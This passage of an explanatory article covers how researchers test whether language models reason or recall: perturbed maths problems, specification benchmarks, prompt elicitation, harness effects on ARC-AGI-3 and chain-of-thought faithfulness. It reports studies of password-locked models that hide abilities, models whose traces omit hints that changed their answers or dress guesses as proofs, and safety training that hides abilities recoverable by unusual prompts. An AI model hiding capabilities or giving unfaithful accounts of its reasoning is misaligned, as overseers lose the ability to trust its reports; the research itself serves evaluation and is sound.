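| Observe | None | Original problem | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 |
| Mutate | New values | 20 eggs, 5 eaten, 6 for baking, $3 each | (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 = 27 |
| Mutate | Useless information | "Her neighbour's ducks lay twice as many eggs." | 18 |
| Imagine | Revised value | "Suppose she baked with 6 eggs instead." | (16 − 3 − 6) × 2 = 14 |
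| Imagine | Extra dependence | "Suppose she also gave 5 eggs to a friend." | (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = 8 |
| Imagine | Extra condition | "Suppose she bakes nothing if the ducks lay more than 15 eggs." | (16 − 3 − 0) × 2 = 26 |

The researchers represented each problem as a short program, which they could alter and run to get the new answer. When a change needed new wording, GPT-4o wrote it and then translated the reworded problem back into a program as a check. Human reviewers found that between 0% and 7% of the variants in a sample were faulty, depending on the type of change.

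Most of the models got about 95% of the original problems right. Nearly all scored around 10 points lower when the problems had new values, while the larger ones handled added irrelevant information fairly well. Scores at the third level were considerably lower. The newest reasoning model in the main comparison was o1-preview, from September 2024, so these results are for an earlier generation of models.

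In *A Ladder of Reasoning*, a blog post about the work, Lawrence says the variants should be no harder for anyone who uses the correct strategy. That is plausible for new values, as long as the numbers stay about the same size. It is doubtful for the third level, where a model has to detect that a later sentence overrides an earlier one and work out what else changes, so it could solve the original by a sound method and still get the variant wrong.

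Xu and colleagues checked whether extra steps explained the low scores. Models did worse on third-level problems with three steps than on original problems with seven, so the number of steps cannot be the main reason. The unfamiliar form of the question could be part of the reason. Most models did much better when the prompt included original problems paired with their variants, though those prompts also included the answer to the original version of the problem being tested.

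The researchers made similar changes to computer programs, such as adding variables that have no effect on the result. The models did worse when the added variables had ordinary names than when they had names like "junk_0". A variable's name makes no difference to what a program does, so the models must have been using the names as cues, a habit that usually saves programmers time.

### Why the pairs matter more than the averages

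Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 65 of their 100 variants. The 15-point drop is the number of problems it solved only in their original form minus the number it solved only as variants, so several quite different sets of results would produce it.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| Only the original right | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Only the variant right | 0 | 10 | 20 |
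| Both wrong | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Pairs where the result changed | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| Chance of so uneven a split by luck | 0.006% | 1.7% | 6% |

The last row is calculated as if each changed pair was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. In Case 1, all 15 changes are losses, which would almost never happen by luck. In Case 3, there are 35 losses and 20 gains, which is much more likely to happen by luck. Comparing only the averages, as if they came from two unrelated sets of problems, would give a chance of about 2% in every case.

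The cases also suggest different explanations. In Case 1, the model may have memorized some of the originals, or the variants may be harder. In Case 3, more than half the results changed, and memorizing the originals cannot explain why the model solved 20 variants after failing the problems they came from. More likely, its method is unreliable on both versions. Some results would change even if the model received the same problem twice, so researchers should run each version several times and subtract the rate at which results change between runs of the same problem.

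Once researchers know which pairs changed, they can also examine the wrong answers. Suppose the egg problem now has 20 eggs, making the right answer 26. A model that answers 18 has probably recalled the original. An answer of 34 comes from not subtracting the eggs used for baking, and 13 comes from not multiplying by the price. All three answers lower average accuracy equally, but only 18 is good evidence of recall.

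### When the familiar answer is the wrong one

A long wrong answer with a known source can be especially revealing. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, a team describes asking Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several computers at once. The model had to be in TLA+, a language for specifying exactly which states a system can be in and how it moves between them. Etcd keeps its computers in agreement using a published method called Raft. Claude's specification had correct syntax and ran without trouble, but it was the one from the appendix of the Raft paper and included very little of Etcd's own details.

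The team then built SysMoBench, a benchmark in which a model receives the source code of one of eleven real systems and writes a specification for it. The first two stages check whether the specification compiles and runs. The third compares it with recordings of the real system, and the fourth checks whether it satisfies properties that must always hold. Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the system's behaviour and 41% on the required properties.

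In one example, Claude Sonnet wrote a specification of ZooKeeper, a system whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server receives a new vote from another server, it overwrites the old one. The specification kept both, as many textbooks on formal methods would, so it allowed situations that can never occur in the real system.

The models' errors are better evidence of reciting than their low scores. The errors follow the textbook where the code does something else, while the low scores could reflect the difficulty of describing a large piece of software. However, SIGOPS also reports that Specula, an agent the same team is developing for this kind of work, gets full marks for behaviour and properties on the current tasks. The team designed both the agent and the test, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, models tend to give the textbook answer when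 asked directly, but systems built on them can do better.

Another approach is to design a task where familiar patterns lead away from the right answer, and see whether a model still gets it right. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this with invented languages. Their paper, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, argues against the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that surface patterns, such as which words often occur together, can explain everything a language model does. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode, OLMo 2, and the base model Llama 3 70B. The prompts described each language's rules but gave no examples of correct output.

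In one task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as VF and PX. These pairs made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical response when the prompt asked for a story in a language made from them, but only 0.2% when the prompt included the same list and asked for an ordinary English story. Seeing the pairs in the prompt was therefore not enough to make GPT-4o use them. For Llama, the difference between the two conditions was too small to be reliable.

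Another task was to translate between two invented systems. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system but the future in the second, so copying it would change the meaning. The hardest version had about 17 rules and used mostly digits and punctuation, so the correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical to the correct answer, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally produced an exact match, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

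Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text and found no relevant matches for the tasks. The models therefore probably didn't recall the answers they got exactly right, and it's hard to see how surface patterns could produce them. Even a few such answers refute the claim that models can never follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with familiar patterns. The evidence from the easier translation task is weaker because the researchers compared the models' answers with random strings, which a model might also beat by merely copying parts of the prompt. The researchers don't claim to have shown reasoning, and the sharp fall in performance on the hardest version suggests that even the better models depended heavily on familiar forms.

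### Other explanations for a drop

A variant can be harder than the original in ways its designers did not intend, as happened with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. The answer key can also be wrong, and if it were wrong for 7 of 100 variants, those errors could account for almost half of a 15-point drop. Irrelevant clauses are another problem because school problems rarely include details that don't matter. A model that tries to use every detail may be calculating correctly but misreading the question.

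People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of problems they can solve. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but far more choose correctly when it is about the legal drinking age, although the logic is the same. Few would conclude that people were not reasoning about the drinking rule. A fairer test would compare a model's drop with people's drop on the same pairs of problems.

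A general method can depend on recall, so the two are not always alternatives. Most adults, for example, know from memory that 5 + 8 is 13 and use a general procedure to carry the one. In base 9, the procedure still works but remembered sums like this one are wrong, so these adults would probably be slow and make mistakes.

A model may also recall some answers and work out others. Suppose it has memorized a share r of the original problems and solves anything else with a probability of 65%. Its score on the originals is then

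r + (1 − r) × 0.65 = 0.80

which gives r ≈ 0.43. So a model that had memorized 43 of the 100 originals would score 80% on them and 65% on the variants. A model that had memorized none of them would get the same two scores if it solved 80% of the originals by its usual method and the variants were simply harder. If the first explanation is right, the memorized answers should sometimes turn up as wrong answers to the variants. In both cases the model solves 65% of problems whose answers it could not have memorized, so a drop like this is no reason to say that it has no method.

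A model that shows no drop may still lack a general method. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and generated problems in 2024, so later models may have trained on them. Even with new material, a model may handle the change through a flexible kind of association. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took a sports article on the day it appeared, replaced most of its content words with nonsense, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate it into normal English. Gemini correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards", but named the wrong teams. It had evidently recognised American football from the numbers and sentence structure.

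Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. Their few examples are enough to show that an ability can remain when nearly all the familiar words are removed, even if it isn't a step-by-step procedure. Nwadike and colleagues would probably call such an ability comprehension. To distinguish it from what they call reasoning, researchers would need problems where association and working through the steps lead to different answers, as in the harder invented languages.

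## Changing how the task is put to the model

A single word in a question can greatly change a model's score. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, had to name the countries where many different places are located. BERT got 31.4% right when the prompt was the place name followed by "is located in which country?" and a blank. With the word "In" added before the blank, it got 51.1%. BERT had learned the same facts in both cases, so the lower score is a poor measure of how much geography it knew.

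Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through a prompt, examples, tools or training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits an ability if it responds well to typical examples of a task, and possesses the ability if it would exhibit it with some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. A researcher testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

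By this definition, one success with a reasonable prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability. A failure shows much less, because the model might succeed with a prompt nobody has tried.

### Why a prompt tests two things at once

The 2021 essay in which nostalgebraist listed five ways of failing a mathematics test also argues that prompting is a bad way to measure what a base model can do. It starts from a comparison with animals. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end. The mouse wants the food, so it will use whatever ability it has. A prompt offers a base model nothing like the food, for these reasons:

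1. Developers train a base model to predict how a text continues, which is not the same as giving the right answer.
2. The training text comes from people with very different amounts of knowledge, so predicting it well often means reproducing the mistakes a particular writer would make.
3. A model can therefore fail because it lacks an ability, or because a correct solution to the researcher's task is not the likeliest continuation of the prompt.
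4. The score mixes how well the model identifies the intended task with how well it can do that task, so it tends to underestimate the ability.
5. Larger models tend to be better at both, so people who read a rise in score as a rise in ability will overestimate what the extra size contributed.

If a model scores nothing when it doesn't attempt the intended task, its score is the share of items it attempts multiplied by its accuracy on those items. Here is an invented example:

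| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Items where it attempts the intended task | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy on those items | 50% | 60% |
| Score | 20% | 54% |

The score understates both models' ability. It also nearly triples from the smaller model to the larger, while accuracy on attempted items rises by only a fifth.

A researcher can reduce the problem by trying many prompts and keeping the best. But nostalgebraist points out that this brings in the researcher's knowledge of language, so the result reflects the person and the model together. It can also bias a comparison between models if people put more effort into finding prompts for the larger one.

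The first three steps are hard to dispute for a base model. Whether the fifth holds depends on the task. Later results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a poor prompt sometimes hides the benefit of model size instead of exaggerating it.

### What examples in the prompt contribute

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, tested the model with prompts containing no solved examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). More examples usually raised the score, and larger models benefited more. OpenAI called this "meta-learning", which suggests that the model was learning new tasks from the prompt, but OpenAI left open in a footnote whether it was only recognising tasks from its training. Nostalgebraist doubted that a model could learn much French from 100 pairs of sentences and asked what the examples were contributing.

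Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, proposed that examples in a prompt mostly indicate which already-learned task the model should do. They tested this on French-to-English translation. The table shows the BLEU scores for a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

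| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their reproduction of OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not reported | not reported |

Ten examples helped considerably with OpenAI's format but made almost no difference with the plain labels. A single example made results with the plain labels worse, because the model sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

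This is good evidence that examples can make up for an unclear prompt, but it comes from one task. OpenAI had also reported 31.4 with one example and 38.3 with 64, and the 64-example result is higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell got only 24.1 when they tried to reproduce the one-example result, so their setup may have differed from OpenAI's. They showed that a clear prompt without examples could beat their own ten-example version of OpenAI's prompt, but they didn't show that it could match OpenAI's best result.

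In a blog post that nostalgebraist quotes at length, the pseudonymous writer janus examined the model's failed outputs. In many of the zero-shot failures, the model had produced a blank line, repeated the French sentence, or written another French sentence instead of translating it. Janus suspected that zero-shot prompts were worse at getting the model to attempt a translation, but that the translations it did attempt were about as good. A further experiment seemed to confirm this.

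An average score cannot show the difference. Suppose a model receives 100 sentences and its overall score is a simple average (the real calculation is slightly more complicated).

| | Sentences attempted | Average score when attempted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 | 35 | 21 |
| Case 2 | 100 | 21 | 21 |

In Case 1, the model translates fairly well but often doesn't attempt a translation. If examples in the prompt get it to attempt 96 sentences, its score rises to 33.6 even though its translations still average 35. In Case 2, the model already attempts every sentence, so the same rise would require better translations. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by scoring attempts separately, but they should check which sentences the model attempted. If it skipped the hard ones, the average of 35 overestimates how well it would translate the full set.

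Later studies of translation also suggest that examples do little to teach the languages. Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) corrupted one side of the example pairs at a time. Corrupting the original sentences had little effect, while corrupting the translations could make the output much worse. If the model were learning matching words from the examples, corrupting either side should do similar damage. *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) reports that in BLOOM, another base model, examples from one pair of languages helped with translation between others. Such examples can show that the task is translation, but they contain little of the vocabulary the model needs.

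Examples may do more in other tasks. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, janus wrote that GPT-3 probably could learn from a prompt, and that "meta-learning" was a misleading description mainly for tasks like translation.

#### When one wording works much better than another

The same comment reports a test in which GPT-3 had to sort five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with an instruction in ordinary English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like the documentation for a Python program. The last prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so janus concluded that GPT-3 had an ability it failed to use in the other conditions.

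In reply, nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure. It might instead have stored, in compressed form, many programming tutorials that show a short list before and after sorting, and a prompt resembling a tutorial would draw on them. On this view, the dependence of GPT-3's performance on wording is evidence against a general ability to sort.

This seriously complicates the search for the best prompt. The 76% result shows that GPT-3 could often sort five numbers, but not how. Testing it on longer lists and unusual numbers would help determine whether it used a sorting procedure or relied on memories of tutorials, since a procedure should still work on them and the memories should be much less useful.

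### Putting food in the maze

Nostalgebraist's remedy was to train the model on the task, so that it no longer has to infer what the researcher wants. A researcher can train it on correct answers or make it part of a larger system that is rewarded for success. The essay calls this "ecological evaluation", but "trained elicitation" is a clearer name because the method relies on a training signal, not on resemblance to natural conditions.

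The essay's main evidence was a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts showed, or its extra size had added very little. Nostalgebraist added that nobody knew which was true, and that no amount of prompting could settle it.

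BERT-Large usually had many more examples than GPT-3, and training on them changed its parameters. Some of what it could do afterwards may have come from that training, which makes the comparison less informative than it seems.

In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a correction saying that "No one knows" had been wrong, because Liu and colleagues had published a way to give GPT models a training signal in March of that year. Their method, P-tuning, replaces the words of a prompt with lists of numbers, which need not correspond to any words, and adjusts them until the model answers well. Nostalgebraist knew of no similar results for models as large as GPT-3, so the question remained open for GPT-3 itself.

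Liu and colleagues tested P-tuning on factual recall without changing the models' own parameters. The table shows how many facts three models recalled with handwritten prompts and with tuned ones.

| Model | Parameters | Handwritten prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 20.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.8% | 54.4% |
| MegatronLM | 11 billion | 23.1% | 64.2% |

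The results support the claim that prompting underestimates ability. They go against the claim about size, however. With handwritten prompts, the largest model was less than 3 points ahead of the smallest, but with tuned prompts it was nearly 18 points ahead. Here, poor prompts hid most of the difference between the models. (They differ in more than size, so size may not explain all of it.)

Some of the improvement may not come from recall. The researchers tuned the prompts on data whose answers were distributed similarly to those in the test, so a tuned prompt could improve the score by favouring common answers. If many of the places in the data are in the United States, for example, a prompt that makes "United States" more likely will raise the score even when the model doesn't know where a place is.

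### Whether training finds an ability or creates one

A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay objected that a model might have an ability that training fails to reach. Nostalgebraist accepted that trained elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, but said the same is true of every test, because it is easier to show that an ability is present than that it is absent. Training has the advantage of pushing the model towards better results, which the model would miss by leaving a helpful ability unused.

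That may still happen if training never brings out the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models in which they had deliberately hidden an ability. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the ability by training the models further on prompts without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When many of the demonstrations were wrong, the model performed worse than it did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used.

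Rewarding correct answers without giving any demonstrations recovered most of the ability to write code, but worked much less well for mathematics when the imitated model was very bad at it. In that case the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward. Training failed to bring out the ability even though the model had it and would have earned a reward for using it. The commenter's objection was therefore right, at least for training by reward alone.

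Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to recover. A password is a simple condition, and they had made each model good at the task before hiding the ability.

The opposite worry is that training adds an ability the model did not have. One precaution is to leave the model's parameters unchanged, as Liu and colleagues did for factual recall. For SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they trained the parameters along with the prompt. Nostalgebraist's correction cites the SuperGLUE results, so it does not fully answer the worry. Nostalgebraist doubted that the distinction mattered much, because adjusting only a small class of parameters can give the benefits of adjusting all of them. Such an adjustment presumably strengthens or weakens existing patterns without adding new ones, but it could also combine existing patterns into something the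 model could not do before.

The amount of training provides some evidence of whether a model already had an ability. One demonstration cannot teach a model to program, so if its coding improves greatly after one, it must already have had most of the ability. After 10,000 demonstrations, that inference is much weaker. Improvement that spreads to another subject is also evidence of existing ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both code and mathematics, training on one could also unlock the other, which is hard to explain as new learning.

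Trained elicitation is better at showing what a model can do than how it does it. Even if training brings out an existing ability, the trained model may use it where the original would have relied on association, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the original model reached its answers.

### Assistants and reasoning models

Nostalgebraist's first premise no longer describes the models most people use. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and they reward reasoning models for correct answers to problems that a program can check. As early as 2021, Janus noticed that OpenAI's first instruction-following models usually attempted a one-line request, while base models responded chaotically. A current assistant that fails a clearly worded arithmetic problem is unlikely to have treated it as part of a story.

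Some of the argument still applies to assistants. An assistant that refuses a request scores zero without attempting it, much as GPT-3 did when it repeated the French sentence. Greenblatt and colleagues cite evidence that many methods of training models to avoid harmful output only hide the relevant abilities, which people can often bring out with an unusual prompt. They also mention a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. This looks like the tendency in nostalgebraist's second premise, where a model matches its answer to the apparent context. A prompt that looks like a test may also change a model's behaviour.

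A model can also misjudge what the researcher intended when it tries to solve a problem. In the grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues studied, a rule based on colour numbers could fit all the examples. When two rules fit, more training to get answers right would not necessarily teach the model which one the designers had in mind.

### One model with two scores

With recent models, much of the disagreement about elicitation has moved from the prompt to the harness. ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC benchmark, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score reflects both the share of games the model solves and how many actions it needs compared with people.

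OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two problems with the standard harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, and it dropped the oldest messages once that record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, since a player who forgets why it made each move will find it hard to learn a game.

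ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives results for a newer model on games that are not public. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

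| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness makes a difference of more than 35 points at every setting. Extra reasoning helps mostly in the Standard harness, perhaps because the model has to reconstruct its understanding of the game repeatedly. In the other harness, extra reasoning has almost no room to improve the results.

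The 62.7% is Astra's result when it worked from its own notes, through an interface that is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% is its result with memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to how OpenAI's customers use it. Neither result measures the model alone, because a model cannot play a long game without software that selects what it sees at each turn.

Astra failed in the Standard harness because it had lost information it needed. It was able to work out the games, since it did so in the other harness. It has that ability by the definition Greenblatt and colleagues use, because it relied on its own earlier reasoning rather than on outside help such as a dictionary. There is also no sign that it misunderstood the task, as GPT-3 did with translation. However, the lower score may reflect a weakness in deciding what to write down, which would matter wherever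 a model has to rely on notes. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness partly because it believes that a future system with general human-level ability should succeed under those conditions.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when the harnesses differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7%, so its lead is about 55 points instead of 92. The larger figure credits the newer model with an improvement that partly came from the software. This resembles the mistake nostalgebraist feared, in which people take better guessing of the task for greater ability.

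But the harness cannot account for everything. Sol scored only 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, which were similar to the Provider Adapter's, although it played a different set of games.

It is hard to tell how Astra achieved the higher score. ARC Prize could read Astra's notes, which recorded objects, rules and plans in shorthand. But the Provider Adapter also passes along reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, and that reasoning may well be what raised the score.

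## The reasoning models write down

A model's chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. The written reasoning, or trace, can be a sound argument that played no part in producing the answer, or a bad argument for an answer that happens to be right. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether a trace is valid and whether it is faithful. A trace is valid if each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps fit together and support the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model actually relied on.

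*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes an easy way to get a valid trace that did not produce the answer. The researchers told a model the correct answer and asked it for convincing steps leading to it. For the problem about the duck eggs, a model might write the correct steps 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, even though it already had the answer.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give an example of an invalid trace with a right answer. A problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

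2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, then tried a single combination for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although one failed combination doesn't rule out the others. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it agreed that the deduction was invalid.

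Arcuschin and colleagues call this trace unfaithful as well, because it presents a guess as a proof. That seems right about the "careful examination", since the trace contains none. But the jump itself may accurately record what the model did, which was to try one case and guess.

Anyone who knows the subject can check validity by reading the trace. Faithfulness is harder to check because the reader has nothing to compare the trace with. Researchers mostly test it by changing the question or the trace and seeing what happens to the answer.

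### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced one such test in 2023. They added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models' answers shifted although their reasoning never mentioned the bias. The usual version now works like this:

1. The researcher asks a question and records the model's answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as option C.
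3. If the model switches to C, the researcher takes the hint to be the cause.
4. The researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, and only questions the model gets right without a hint, so that the model's ordinary mistakes don't count as switches. Its questions are open-ended, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by luck.

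Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of this kind, using six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its trace ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but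 fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A model can score higher than another and still have more answers with a hidden influence. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with hints. Model A switches its answer 10 times and acknowledges the hint in 4 of those traces, for a score of 40%. Model B switches 60 times and acknowledges the hint in 48, for a score of 80%. Model B therefore has 12 switched answers where the hint goes unacknowledged, twice as many as Model A.

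The score also depends on the grader. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Some traces are hard to classify. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tells its grader to count a trace that settles on an option because "it seems to be the expected answer". This is reasonable, but a stricter grader might require the trace to mention the hint itself.

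Not every switch comes from the hint, either. Suppose a model chooses C in 30% of runs without a hint and in 50% with one. If the hint never pushes the model away from C, the model would have chosen C anyway in about three out of five of the hinted runs where it did so, and a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate in those runs. Young reduced this problem by removing the randomness from the models' word choice. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measures it instead, by running two small models 500 times on each question under every condition and a third model 200 times.

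Researchers also disagree about what a trace has to include. Nwadike and colleagues cite an argument by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) that many of these tests treat an incomplete account as if it had nothing to do with the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for an argument for answer C, find one, and choose C because of it. The trace would then contain the argument but not mention the hint. That omission matters more to someone checking for bias than to someone checking a proof.

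Most of these figures concern the trace, the text that a model writes before its reply. Young also searched for keywords and found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of these traces but in only 28.6% of the final replies. He suggests that the models suppress the information, but they may just be leaving it out of a short reply. In either case, someone who reads only the final reply will usually see no mention of the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates this kind of acknowledgment from faithfulness, since a trace can contain the right keywords without accurately describing what drove the answer.

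### Changing the written steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the trace by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. If the model relies on what it has written, at least some of these changes should affect its answer.

Suppose a model working on the egg problem has written 16 − 3 = 13, and a researcher changes the 13 to 12 before letting it continue. A model that uses the written number should continue with 12 − 4 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16. If it still answers 18, it may not have used the trace, or it may have corrected the error, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one.

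*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this procedure, changing one step, removing the steps after it and making the model continue. The researchers accept that the situation is artificial but point out that models increasingly have to work with steps they did not write, such as a tool's output or another model's reasoning. In those settings, it also matters in practice whether a wrong step changes the answer.

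Cutting the trace short shows when the model settles on its answer. Lanham and colleagues did this after every sentence and recorded the answer the model gave at that point. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half is post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the answer was fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) applies a similar method to reasoning models, but only to traces that improve the answer, because when a model would have been right without writing anything, the test reveals little about what its steps contribute.

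Much of the written reasoning seems to contribute little to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps hardly lowered the models' performance. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how strongly each step depends on the ones before it, and finds signs that the first and last steps have a special influence.

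Lanham and colleagues warn that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. A model could compute 9 × 2 = 18 within the network and then write down the same calculation. The written calculation would not affect the answer but would still correctly describe how the model reached it.

A trace's effect on a model's answers also doesn't prove that the model needs the trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested versions of a model from an earlier and a later stage of training on arithmetic that involves carrying. The two versions solved 99% and 98% of the problems without written reasoning. Supplying complete traces still influenced their answers, and accuracy was 7 and 4 points higher with traces from the later version than with traces from the earlier one. The models evidently followed the supplied text even on problems they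 could solve without it.

### Why a necessary trace can still be a poor report

Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could work as well as a readable chain of thought. The dots are necessary in the sense that deleting them would lower the model's accuracy, but they don't show how the model solved the problem. Each extra dot gives the network another position where it can compute, and the computation doesn't have to appear in the text.

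Readable traces could work partly in the same way. A model might depend on the space a paragraph takes up, or on a single number in it, without using the surrounding explanation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat a trace as an "externalized computational state", closer to a working memory than to a message. Similarly, someone who writes the note "13, then 9" may rely on it even though other readers can't tell from it why those numbers matter.

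A trace can also leave out what decided the answer. If a hint leads a model to prefer C and the model then needs several written steps to build a case for C, deleting those steps might well change the answer. They are still a poor report of why the model chose C, because the preference came from the hint. This trace would do well on tests that change the steps but badly on a hint test.

The two properties may be more closely related on difficult tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. This is plausible for long calculations, where a model that cannot keep the intermediate results in the network has to write them down correctly. It is less plausible for influences on the model's judgement, such as a user's stated opinion, because these can affect the model without being written down.

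### Asking the same question both ways round

Hints and altered traces are unusual conditions, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The two answers must differ unless the places are equally far south. They generated 4,834 pairs on subjects including geography and film release dates, and filtered out ambiguous cases.

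In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, reasoning correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern. They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, and it again answered no, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It gave that wrong answer in 126 of 200 runs. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that applied the first argument to the second question would have answered yes.

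A single contradiction could be a slip, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
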